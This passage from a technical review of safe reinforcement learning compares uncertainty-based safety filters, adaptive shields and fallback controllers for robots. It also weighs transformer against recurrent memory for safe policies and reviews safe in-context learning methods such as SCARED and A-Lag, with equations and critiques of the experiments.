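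UNISafe raised the success rate in all six cases, so in these tests the filter did not make the robot less useful. On average, failures fell by 34 percentage points, successes rose by 16 and unfinished tasks rose by 18. A penalty for uncertainty during training was a poor substitute for a filter. The policy trained on recorded data had such a penalty, yet it failed in 95% of episodes with varied blocks when it had no filter.

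The choice of uncertainty score affects how often caution leaves a task unfinished. With ordinary variance as the score, the filter left many more tasks unfinished than standard UNISafe did. It also had slightly fewer failures, but chance could explain that difference. If an unfinished task counts as zero, the variance version is better only if a failure is more than nine times as bad as a success is good.

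The car experiment also needed an exception to prevent excessive caution. A car that avoids the obstacle may drive into an area that is safe but not covered by the training images, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot in the real world would need another way to learn which unfamiliar places are harmless.

Evidence from other researchers is less favourable to UNISafe. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested it on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they introduced a mismatch between the world model and the observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they compared but often left the task unfinished. Its uncertainty score repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the fallback policy until the robot stalled. They suggest that disagreement is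 more common in a task with so many possible movements and contacts.

### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

UNISafe can also be too permissive. Cao and Bansal trained it on the model car's normal behaviour and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car collided with an obstacle, and the uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the collision because the networks all made nearly the same wrong prediction.

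At each step, their own filter measures the world model's error, which is the distance between the predicted internal state and the one inferred from the new observation. It uses past errors to draw a ball around the next prediction, finds the lowest safety value inside the ball and intervenes if that value is too low. Larger errors produce a larger ball, so the filter intervenes more readily.

Adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that updates as new data arrives, sets the radius of the ball. If the target is to exceed the radius in a share $\alpha$ of steps, the working error rate changes by

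$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. An error outside the ball lowers the working rate by 0.04, which enlarges the next ball, while an error inside raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring the rate to zero and the radius to its maximum. The researchers set this maximum from recorded runs because a very large ball would include internal states that make no physical sense.

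They prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps with an error outside the ball is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of errors in a normal run that may exceed the maximum radius. In the simulated arm task, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.1 and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ was 0.05. The bound is then 47% for a run of 100 steps and about 32% for one of 1,000, so it is fairly loose. It also limits how often predictions fall outside the ball, not how often the robot fails. Finally, it assumes that the new run resembles the recorded ones, which may not hold in a slippery zone or once the filter's own interventions change the robot's path.

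In the experiments, the filter did better than this guarantee might suggest. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. In the simulated arm task with mismatched observations, the filter had the highest success rate but also had more failures than UNISafe.

Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts with each of four filters under three conditions, 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When observations arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Delayed readings were also among the hardest faults to detect in the lunar-lander tests.

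The new filter becomes more cautious than usual only after at least one bad prediction. It starts each run with the largest ball because it lacks data, but a sudden change later in the run could cause an accident before the ball has grown. It also took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, which was still fast enough for a robot that acted 15 times a second.

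### Planning for bad luck without imagining the impossible

A ball extends equally in every direction, so it can include states that could never follow from the robot's action. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, try to consider only bad outcomes that could happen. They illustrate the problem with a version of the model car whose steering sometimes reverses. If the car turns right to avoid an obstacle, it may swing left and hit the obstacle. Driving straight past the obstacle is safer, because a reversal then has no effect. But a filter that allowed for any change in direction would reject driving straight as well.

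LUCID considers alternative predictions that are statistically close to the world model's own and excludes those that an OOD detector flags. It then looks for the action with the best result under the worst remaining prediction. This also addresses a weakness of UNISafe, which plans for the expected outcome without accounting for aleatoric uncertainty. On a real robot arm, a safety filter built with LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, LUCID helped a robot choose among the actions its policy proposed, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

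### Can the agent reduce its uncertainty instead?

If the uncertainty comes from an unknown physical property, such as friction or mass, the agent may be able to estimate that property from the effects of its own actions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on this idea.

The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several fixed functions, which are neural networks trained in advance:

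$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

Only the weights $b_i$ change during an episode. Suppose a car's speed changes by $b_1$ times the throttle minus $b_2$ times the current speed. From a standstill, full throttle (1) adds 0.5, so $b_1$ is 0.5. At a speed of 2, full throttle adds only 0.3, so $b_2$ is 0.1. Without noise, these two observations are enough to predict every later change in speed. The real method fits the weights to many observations by least squares and gives the policy those weights as extra inputs.

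When the agent is close to an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It accepts an action if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the required distance by more than $2\Gamma_t$, where $\Gamma_t$ is a margin based on recent prediction errors. The margin is doubled because the predicted positions of both the agent and the obstacle may be wrong. The shield then picks at random from the highest-scoring safe actions. If none is safe enough, it picks the one with the best score and the agent carries on.

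Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a safety violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. They set $\delta$ at 2%. If a safe action is always available, the bound is 2%, but if none is available at one step in ten, it rises to 11.8%. Nothing in the theorem limits $\bar\epsilon$, so the bound is weakest when the agent is trapped. The shield also runs without the margin for the first 100 steps of each episode while it collects data, and this is when it knows least about the new conditions.

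The researchers tested the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions, using two simulated robots and four navigation tasks. In training, properties such as mass and friction ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 times their normal values. The out-of-distribution tests used values of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal and added obstacles. The combined method kept safety violations low and reward high in these tests, even though it had to infer the physical values that the competing algorithms were given.

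Results were more mixed under training conditions, where the combined method had fewer violations than a competing algorithm, RCPO, in only 19 of 32 comparisons (eight combinations of robot and task, each tested with four numbers of sampled actions). Kwon and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to prediction errors, which can make an unsafe action look safe. The method made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run.

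Estimating hidden properties has an advantage over avoiding unfamiliar conditions, because a robot that has worked out how slippery the floor is can resume its task. But the weighted sum can represent only the kinds of change that the fixed functions cover. If a wheel jams and the training data included no jammed wheels, the predictions may stay wrong however many observations the robot collects. The margin would then grow, and the shield might find no acceptable action.

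### Handing over control

A robot can also hand over to a person when its fallback policy is unreliable. In Seo and colleagues' extension of UNISafe, the robot halts and requests human help if the filter would override the task policy but the fallback action's uncertainty also exceeds the threshold. In the Jenga task, the filter kept working when the target block changed colour, but the robot halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the robot would halt unnecessarily or fail to halt when it should.

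Stopping works in Jenga because an arm that holds still usually leaves the tower standing. It would not help the model car, which cannot stop, or the simulated vehicle that overheated when it stopped in a hot zone.

A simpler backup controller can take over immediately, but it has to be safe from wherever it takes over. Mootz and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the backup controller avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. They prove that switching to the backup in a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state if the dynamics are deterministic. But this guarantee depends on knowing the dynamics. A car travelling at 10 metres per second on a dry road needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. On ice, it may brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 50 metres. Braking alone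 would therefore prevent a collision with an obstacle 20 metres ahead on the dry road, but not on ice.

Simple rules can also prevent one harm by causing another, as the fixed-rule glucose shield did when it traded low-glucose events for high ones.

Returning control to the policy can also cause problems. The drone with recurrent memory sometimes crashed after a supervisor handed back the steering. Cao and Bansal found a milder version of this. Their robot left some tasks unfinished after the filter moved it to safety, because the task policy had never learned to resume from there. Training the task policy with the filter switched on might help, since the policy would practise continuing after an intervention.

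## Does a transformer memory make a safe policy more reliable?

A better memory might prevent a policy from proposing dangerous actions, whereas filters and fallback policies intervene after it has proposed them. In 2021, Jeddi and colleagues combined a transformer memory with a Lyapunov safety constraint, and their agent hit fewer obstacles during training than three competing methods. But their experiments don't show that the transformer caused the improvement, or that the agent would stay safe in an unfamiliar grid. Other comparisons of transformers with recurrent networks measured reward instead of safety, and the best design differed from task to task.

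### One decision in the 2021 system

The system combines a transformer that summarises the history, an ensemble of networks that predicts safety violations, and a learner that applies the Lyapunov condition.

At each step of a crossing, the transformer receives everything the agent has observed and done so far, along with the cost of each move and every hit on an obstacle. It turns this history into a list of numbers. The ensemble takes those numbers and a candidate sequence of actions for the next few steps, and each network estimates the probability $P$ that the sequence would violate the safety constraint. The estimates vary because of the networks' different training samples and Monte Carlo dropout. The agent then takes the actions that minimise

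$$\lambda_e\,\mathbb{E}[P] + \lambda_v\sqrt{\text{Var}[P]},$$

where the first term is the average estimate and the second is the standard deviation, each with its own weight.

The Lyapunov learner, a safe deep Q-network (SDQN) from Chow and colleagues' 2018 paper, receives the same summary of the history. SDQN estimates how many hits the current policy will take in a crossing and how many steps the crossing will last, then spreads any spare hits over the steps as an extra allowance. It searches for the action probabilities with the highest expected reward within this allowance and trains the policy network to reproduce them.

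It is unclear how far the Lyapunov condition limits what the agent does while it learns. In the published algorithm, the ensemble rule selects from all available actions, the agent executes the selected action, and SDQN learns from the result. No step removes actions that violate the Lyapunov condition, yet Jeddi and colleagues rely on SDQN to keep exploration safe.

### A weight that rewards uncertainty

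If $\lambda_v$ is positive, the rule penalizes actions whose risk estimates differ across the networks. Jeddi and colleagues set $\lambda_v$ to −2000, so their rule favors those actions.

In the earlier five-network example, two actions had the same average violation probability of 0.10, but their standard deviations were 0.014 and 0.15. With a weight of −2000, the second term is about −28 for the first action and −301 for the second. Because the averages are equal, the rule picks the action that the networks disagree about more, whatever the weight on the average. The paper doesn't give that weight, but if it were 1, the rule would prefer an action with an average risk of 50% and a standard deviation of 0.001 to one for which every network predicts zero risk.

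The minus sign could be a misprint, but it fits the paper's explanation. Jeddi and colleagues argue that a strong aversion to uncertainty would discourage exploration and keep the agent from learning the best policy, and they say their choice led to higher reward early in training. Trying uncertain actions is a sensible way to learn because the outcomes are informative, but it is a poor way to stay safe in unfamiliar surroundings, where the networks tend to disagree most. The paper does not give a different weight for use after training, so safety would then depend on SDQN, and a Lyapunov guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent trained.

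### What the grid experiments measured

In the first set of experiments, the obstacles stayed still and the agent saw either an image of the whole grid or only its own position. Jeddi and colleagues compared the full system with SDQN alone, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. They varied the density of obstacles and set a limit of 5 hits. TRPO-Lagrangian never found a policy within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian met it at almost every density but earned much less reward. The full system had the fewest hits throughout, and its reward exceeded SDQN's most clearly in the most crowded grids.

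SDQN also took until near the end of training to stay within the limit, whereas the full system did so from the first episodes. In the harder task with moving obstacles and a window of 5 by 8 cells, the full system again learned a safe policy, SDQN became safe late in training, and the Lagrangian methods never became safe.

Fewer early violations would be valuable for a robot that has to learn in the real world. But Jeddi and colleagues make a different claim in their abstract, that earlier methods fail to stay safe on unseen OOD observations in partially observable environments. All the curves come from training, where the moving obstacles make every crossing slightly different but always follow the same rules. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that their agent is also safer at deployment, but they report no separate test with a new layout, faster obstacles or a faulty window.

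The experiments also can't isolate the effect of the transformer. SDQN alone lacks both the transformer and the ensemble, so either could explain the difference. Jeddi and colleagues mainly credit the memory, even for the grids with fixed obstacles where the agent sees the whole map. The current image in those grids already shows everything that matters, so the gain there probably comes from something else, such as how the agent explores under the ensemble rule. Running the full system with a GRU in place of the transformer, and again with no memory, would separate these explanations.

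The Lagrangian baselines may have been weak too. Jeddi and colleagues chose the penalty weight by grid search, which suggests that it stayed fixed during each run. Fixed weights worked badly in Achiam and colleagues' experiments with a four-legged robot.

As further evidence of memory, the paper shows which actions receive the most attention after 10,000 episodes. In one case, moving towards the destination is among them, even though the destination lies outside the window. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that memory guides the agent there. But if the destination was in the same place in every crossing, the network could have learned its location during training without remembering anything from the current crossing. In a grid with a different destination, that knowledge would lead the agent the wrong way.

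These criticisms concern the 2021 paper and may not apply to Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh's 2023 journal article, *Memory-Augmented Lyapunov-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A more recent method, *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, combines a transformer with a Lyapunov condition in a different way. At test time, its transformer generates imagined trajectories, keeps those that satisfy the condition and uses them as context for its next actions.

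### Why the transformer needed gates

Jeddi and colleagues took their transformer design from *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019). Before that paper, ordinary transformers often did no better in reinforcement learning than choosing actions at random.

A transformer layer has two parts, the attention calculation and a small network that processes each step separately. Each part adds its output to its input, and the ordinary design then rescales the sum. Over 12 layers, this rescaling considerably alters the current observation. Parisotto and colleagues moved the rescaling to the input of each part, which leaves a direct path from the first layer to the last. At the start of training, when the two parts contribute little, the policy can act on the current observation almost as if it had no memory. They suggest that this helps because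 an agent has to learn basic skills, such as walking, before it can use a memory of where it has been.

They also replaced each addition with a gate. If $x$ is the input to a part of the layer and $y$ is its output, the gate computes

$$g = (1-z)\odot x + z\odot\hat h, \qquad z = \sigma(Wy + Ux - b),$$

where $\hat h$ is a mixture of $x$ and $y$, $\sigma$ squeezes its input to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$. Parisotto and colleagues start with $b = 2$. If $Wy$ and $Ux$ begin near zero, $z$ is about 0.12, so each gate passes on 88% of $x$. A four-layer network has eight gates, which together pass on about 36% of the original signal. With $b = 0$, each gate passes on half, and only 0.4% gets through all eight. In a navigation task, four-layer networks learned much faster with $b = 2$.

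These gates use the same equation as a GRU. A GRU uses it to control what is kept from one time step to the next, but here it controls how much each layer changes the signal passing through the network. The gates make training more stable, but they don't erase a bad observation from the stored history.

Parisotto and colleagues tested the gated transformer on 30 game levels, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a human gets 100. The ordinary transformer scored 5.0, an LSTM 99.3 and the gated transformer 117.6. The gated transformer's lead over the LSTM was largest on levels that required memory. It had seven times as many parameters as the LSTM, but a version about a third its size still scored 111.5. In a separate maze, the training loss did not diverge in any of 25 runs for either the LSTM or the gated transformer.

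These choices matter less in smaller networks. In *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on the last 50 observations. Without gates, it generally learned faster and more stably than an LSTM on small memory tasks. Adding gates raised the average success rate only from 88% to 89%, while moving the rescaling lowered it to 75%. Success fell further, to 53%, when the network learned during training from its value estimates at only the latest step instead of at every step in the window.

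### How a transformer tells recent from old

Attention by itself ignores order. If someone shuffled the stored records, the result would be the same. Relative position encoding corrects this by making the match score depend on how long ago each record arrived:

$$s_{tr} = x_t^{\top}W_q^{\top}\,(W_k x_r + p_{t-r}),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $x_r$ is the record from step $r$, and $p_{t-r}$ represents a gap of $t-r$ steps. A network that has learned to use an obstacle's position from two steps ago can then do so at step 10 or step 3,000. If $p$ depended on the step number instead, step 3,000 would be completely new to an agent trained on 100-step episodes.

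The gap between a past record and the current step can also be unfamiliar. An agent trained on 100-step episodes has never used a record from 500 steps ago. Limiting the context window keeps every gap within the range seen in training, but the agent loses older records.

Adaptive attention span lets training choose that limit. A mask $m_z$ multiplies the weight of each record:

$$a_{tr} = \frac{m_z(t-r)\,e^{s_{tr}}}{\sum_q m_z(t-q)\,e^{s_{tq}}}.$$

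The mask falls from 1 to 0 as a record gets older than the learned span $z$. A transformer runs several attention calculations side by side, and each learns its own span. Learning the spans saves computation and suits tasks whose episodes vary in length. A corrupted observation also drops out of a short-span calculation sooner. But the spans reflect what was useful in training. If the last 20 steps were enough there, the agent may be unable to look back far enough in an environment where a hazard returns every 50 steps.

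### Why a longer history can weaken attention

The weights in an attention calculation sum to 1, so each new record competes with the old ones. Suppose one record holds a vital cue and has a match score of $s$, while the other $n-1$ records have a score of 0. The cue's weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}.$$

With $s = 5$, the cue gets 60% of the weight among 100 records, 13% among 1,000 and 4% among 4,000. Its score would have to rise to 8.7 to keep 60% among 4,000, but training on 100-step episodes does not require a score that high.

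*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a general form of this result. For a given transformer, changing one of $n$ past inputs changes the final output by at most a constant divided by $n$.

Suppose a machine's guard switches between locked and unlocked each time someone presses a button. The agent sees the presses but not the guard, so it has to track whether the number of presses is odd or even. One extra press reverses the correct action, however long ago it happened. In a transformer, that press's effect on the output shrinks as the episode goes on. Lu and colleagues prove that if the policy's response varies smoothly with the transformer's output, the policy cannot solve this kind of task for all episode lengths. A recurrent network can solve it by storing one bit and flipping it at each press.

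The proof does not cover policies that always take the action with the highest estimated value, because even a tiny difference in those estimates can change the choice. Researchers have constructed a transformer that solves the odd-or-even problem with such a policy, but noise can easily change a decision that depends on a tiny difference. Limiting the window would not help either, because the agent could not count the earliest presses.

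A second theorem concerns tasks like a shell game with five cups, where each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. A transformer of fixed depth performs the same number of sequential operations however many swaps there are. Lu and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory and with limited numerical precision, such a transformer would need an impractically large number of parameters to track a long enough game. They know of no existing benchmark with discrete states that is this hard, so this limit may rarely matter in practice.

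The shrinking influence of old inputs also has a safety advantage, because it limits the harm that a single corrupted observation can do in a long episode. But the constant may be large, and the effect of a fault that affects a fixed share of all observations would not fade at all. In the *POPGym Arcade* tests, shuffling the first few frames was enough to change a transformer's action values.

### Carrying information between windows

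A transformer with a limited context window can pass a summary from one segment of an episode to the next. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) does this with memory tokens, which are extra inputs that the network reads at the start of each segment and rewrites at the end. In one of the paper's games, the agent must collect items of the same colour as a pillar that is visible only during the first 45 steps. Cherepanov and colleagues trained several transformers on the first 90 steps of recorded episodes and then let them play for up to 2,100 steps.

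In episodes with a red pillar, an ordinary transformer's return fell by nearly half once the pillar had left the transformer's context window. The three designs that passed information between segments stayed stable, and the new one had the highest return. These results show that a transformer can work in episodes far longer than those in training only if it has a recurrent memory. A memory that can retain a colour for 2,000 steps could presumably retain an error for just as long.

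Cherepanov and colleagues also prove a minimum for how much of the memory survives each update. As a share of the old memory, it is

$$1-\sqrt{2\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)},$$

where $m$ is the number of memory tokens and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how closely the new content matches the old. With one token and a perfect match, everything survives. With two or more tokens, the formula gives zero or less, so it guarantees nothing.

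### Which memory earns the most reward?

According to *MATE* (2026), transformers are much better at long-range memory, while recurrent networks need fewer computing resources to run on long histories but are hard to train over them. Researchers broadly agree about this trade-off.

Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the best memory design depends on what the agent has to remember. In the T-Maze, which only requires recalling a cue, the transformer did about as well as an LRU and much better than an LSTM. They also tested eight simulated robot tasks in which the agent sees either positions or velocities and has to infer the rest. On these tasks, the LRU averaged 88.2, the LSTM 74.6 and the transformer 39.3. The transformer lost to the LRU on all eight tasks and to the LSTM on five. When the agents could see everything, the three designs performed about equally well, so the gap came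 from the hidden information. Most physical safety problems involve both kinds of memory. For example, a driver has to remember a warning sign and also keep estimating the speed of a car that has passed behind a lorry.

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, found a GRU best in a different setting. Their agents first learn from recorded behaviour without rewards, then must perform a new task without further training. The method uses one model to predict where a policy will lead and another to infer the task. On a simulated walker whose observations sometimes went blank, replacing the GRU with a transformer or a state-space model lowered the reward in every case. When both models used one of these alternatives, training collapsed. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the two models combine badly, but leave the cause to future work.

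In the same study, Jeen and colleagues also tested agents under changed dynamics. They trained the agents on simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, then tested them at 1 and 2 times normal. Agents with a GRU matched or beat all the others. Agents that were simply given their last four observations and actions usually did worse than agents with no memory. The test didn't include a transformer.

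The size of the experiments could explain part of the disagreement. Parisotto and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 10 billion steps of experience, while Jeen and colleagues used much smaller memories and 1 million learning steps. The training method may matter too, as it did for Esslinger and colleagues. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says transformers have had a more modest impact in reinforcement learning than in other fields, and attributes this to the computation they require and their lack of recurrence.

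A memory may not need training. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) froze GRUs and LRUs at random weights and trained only the rest of the agent. On 18 memory tasks, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. On partially observed robot tasks, the frozen networks earned 95% and 92% of the trained networks' reward. Training helped most when the agent had to recall a cue after a long delay. The trained LRU was always right after 512 steps, but the frozen one was always right only up to 256.

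This result makes the missing comparison in the 2021 grid experiments more important. If random memories can do almost as well as trained ones, an agent's success doesn't show that its memory has learned anything specific about the task.

| Study | Best memory | Measured | Unfamiliar conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisotto and colleagues | Gated transformer | Reward | None |
| Jeddi and colleagues | Gated transformer (no other memory tested) | Reward and safety cost | None |
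| Esslinger and colleagues | Transformer | Success rate | None |
| Cherepanov and colleagues | Transformer with memory tokens | Reward | Longer episodes |
| Lu and colleagues | LRU | Reward | Longer sequences in one group of tasks |
| Jeen and colleagues | GRU | Reward | Changed dynamics (GRU only) |
| Wang and colleagues | LRU, trained or frozen (no transformer tested) | Reward and success rate | None |

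Only the 2021 system was tested for safety, and Jeddi and colleagues didn't compare its transformer with another type of memory. The other studies can help a designer choose a memory that performs well, but a policy can earn high reward and still violate safety constraints, as the attacks on Liu and colleagues' robots showed.

### How predictably does each memory forget?

Reliability also depends on how an agent recovers from a bad observation. Wang, He and Jin offer some guidance by showing mathematically that an LRU always forgets its starting state. If two copies start from different memories and then receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks to at most $\rho^t$ of its original size after $t$ steps, where $\rho < 1$ is the largest decay factor in the network. A designer can read $\rho$ from the weights before using the agent, and in a frozen LRU it is fixed before training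 begins.

A GRU has no such general guarantee. Wang, He and Jin construct one in which a number in the memory follows

$$w_t = \tfrac12 w_{t-1} + \tfrac12\tanh(2w_{t-1}).$$

If this number starts at exactly 0, it stays there. An error of 0.001 grows by about half at each step at first, then levels off near 0.96 and never fades. In the example, the error does no harm because the rest of the agent ignores this number, but the design of a GRU doesn't ensure that. Researchers have derived conditions under which a GRU forgets its starting state, and a designer could check whether a trained network meets them.

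In a transformer with a limited window, an observation can influence the output for only a limited number of steps, though that number can be large. Parisotto and colleagues' network has 12 layers that each store 512 steps, so an observation can influence the output for up to 6,144 steps. All these limits assume that the error does not change later inputs, but it did in Conrad and colleagues' drone flights.

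## Can an agent learn a new environment's dangers from its own history?

An agent can learn where some of a new environment's dangers are without changing its network, but it often has to run into them first. In a simulated room with hidden obstacles, a shield called Q-Barrier cut average collisions per episode from 1.66 to 0.87, and the agent reached its goal more often. In two robot navigation tasks, however, agents caused more harm in the first episodes with the shield than without it. Harm also rose again when the agents ran for much longer than in training.

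### Adapting with frozen weights

In-context reinforcement learning trains one policy on many related tasks and then freezes its weights. In a new task, the agent goes through several episodes, and its history of observations, actions and rewards carries over from one to the next. The policy, usually a transformer, takes this history as input when choosing each action. Because the weights and the task stay the same, any improvement in average results from the first episode to the tenth must come from the history.

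Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add costs to the history and a safety limit to the objective. If $G_k$ is the reward in episode $k$, $C_k$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit, the policy should solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \ \text{ for every } k .$$

The limit applies even to the first episode, when the agent knows nothing about the particular task it faces.

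The simplest test, SafeDarkRoom, is a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent starts in the middle and observes only its own position. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the room stays the same for 50 episodes. In two continuous versions, called Point and Car, a simulated robot senses its own position and movement but has no sensor for detecting obstacles at a distance. In two further tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, a robot runs under a hidden speed limit.

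Moeini and colleagues make the test rooms unfamiliar by placing goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in testing. In training, the chance that a draw places an obstacle in a particular cell is proportional to $e^{-0.5\,x}$, where $x$ is the cell's distance from the centre, so a cell one step from the centre is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as a cell four steps away. For testing, they reverse the sign of the exponent, which makes the farther cell about 4.5 times as likely as the nearer one.

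This test is harder than the usual one, which places goals in new locations among familiar ones, but the two sets of rooms still overlap. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap vanishes as a scaling factor grows without limit, but that factor is only 0.5 in the rooms they used. HalfCheetah and Ant are easier tests because their speed limits come from the same range in testing as in training.

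### How SCARED puts a price on harm

SCARED, the training method that Moeini and colleagues propose, is a variant of the Lagrangian approach. Enforcing a limit on every episode by giving each one its own penalty weight fixes the number of episodes in advance, and the weights for late episodes get fewer updates if some training runs are short. A single shared weight avoids both problems, but with an ordinary penalty, episodes below the limit can offset a violation in another episode. Suppose the limit is 5 and the expected costs of three episodes are 9, 4 and 2. The differences from the limit are 4, −1 and −3, which sum to zero, so the penalty would be zero despite the violation in the first episode.

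SCARED counts only the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C_k]-d\big).$$

In the example, the penalty is $4\lambda$, and episodes below the limit can't offset those above it. After each policy update, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the largest excess in any episode, or lowers it if every episode is below the limit.

Moeini and colleagues prove that if this process settles, it settles on a policy that earns the most reward possible within the limit. They also prove that it can settle on any such policy, provided $\lambda$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh any reward gained by violating the limit. They don't prove that training reaches such a policy. They also assume that penalty weights can reproduce the constrained solution, which Ma and colleagues showed can fail when the limit has to hold in every plausible environment.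 In practice, the algorithm can only optimise costs in the training rooms, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet the limit in a new kind of room.

The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input, which starts at the limit and falls with each cost. Because training uses many limits, a user can choose one at test time without retraining. In the tests, SCARED agents earned more reward with a larger budget, and nearly all their episodes stayed within it. Their rewards rose and their costs fell over successive episodes in all five tasks. Two methods that instead updated the policy's weights in each new task did not learn to be both safe and successful.

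An agent's costs can fall even if it hasn't learned where the obstacles are. In SafeDarkRoom, an agent that remembers the goal can walk straight to it, which ends the episode and leaves less time to hit anything. Moving the goal after 25 episodes while leaving the obstacles in place would test whether the agent has also learned the obstacles' positions.

### Learning by imitating a learner

Safe algorithm distillation, which Moeini and colleagues used as a baseline, needs only recorded training runs, whereas SCARED needs live access to the training environments. The designer runs an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and records everything it does, from its first episodes to its last. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from the history so far. Since the recorded behaviour improves over time, a transformer that predicts it well should also improve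 as its own history grows.

This worked in SafeDarkRoom, though more slowly than SCARED and with about four times as many environment steps. It did badly elsewhere. On Ant, cost rose and reward fell from episode to episode.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, trace part of the problem to the recordings. An algorithm that trains under one fixed limit shows how a policy improves, but not how to search an unknown room cheaply or how to behave when little budget is left. They replaced it with a hand-designed teacher that searches until it finds the goal and then exploits what it has found. In their grid world, the teacher tries a new move with probability

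$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{B}{B_{\max}},$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is 15, and otherwise usually waits. With the full budget it always tries something new, but with 3 left it does so only 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost.

Varying the teacher's starting budget across recordings, instead of always starting from the maximum, raised the student's final reward in the grid world by 0.17 and lowered its cost by about 0.8 per episode. In the two navigation tasks, it nearly doubled the reward but did not consistently lower costs.

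The November paper's other addition, A-Lag, adjusts the student's caution while it is in use. A small extra network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$ before rescaling. The penalty weight starts at zero and changes after each episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{C_k - d}{B_{\max}},$$

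within fixed bounds. In the grid world $\eta$ is 1, so an episode that costs 9 against a limit of 3 raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.4. An action whose predicted cost is one unit higher than another's then loses a third of its relative weight. This is the familiar Lagrangian update, moved from training to deployment and based on a single episode.

The table compares the student with and without A-Lag on unfamiliar tasks. Reward is the average over the last three episodes, while the other figures cover all episodes.

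| Task | Reward, distillation | Reward, A-Lag | Cost, distillation | Cost, A-Lag | Over budget, distillation | Over budget, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.89 | 0.83 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 23% | 18% |
| Point | 0.17 | 0.16 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 14% | 14% |
| Car | 0.49 | 0.46 | 14.8 | 11.8 | 21% | 16% |
| HalfCheetah | 207 | 219 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 12% | 16% |
| Ant | 351 | 286 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 36% | 18% |

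A-Lag had the lower average cost in every task, but the differences in Point and HalfCheetah are small enough to be due to chance. On Ant, the same network with $\lambda$ held at zero had an even lower cost, 3.5, so the multiplier doesn't explain A-Lag's advantage over plain distillation, which probably reflects variation between training runs.

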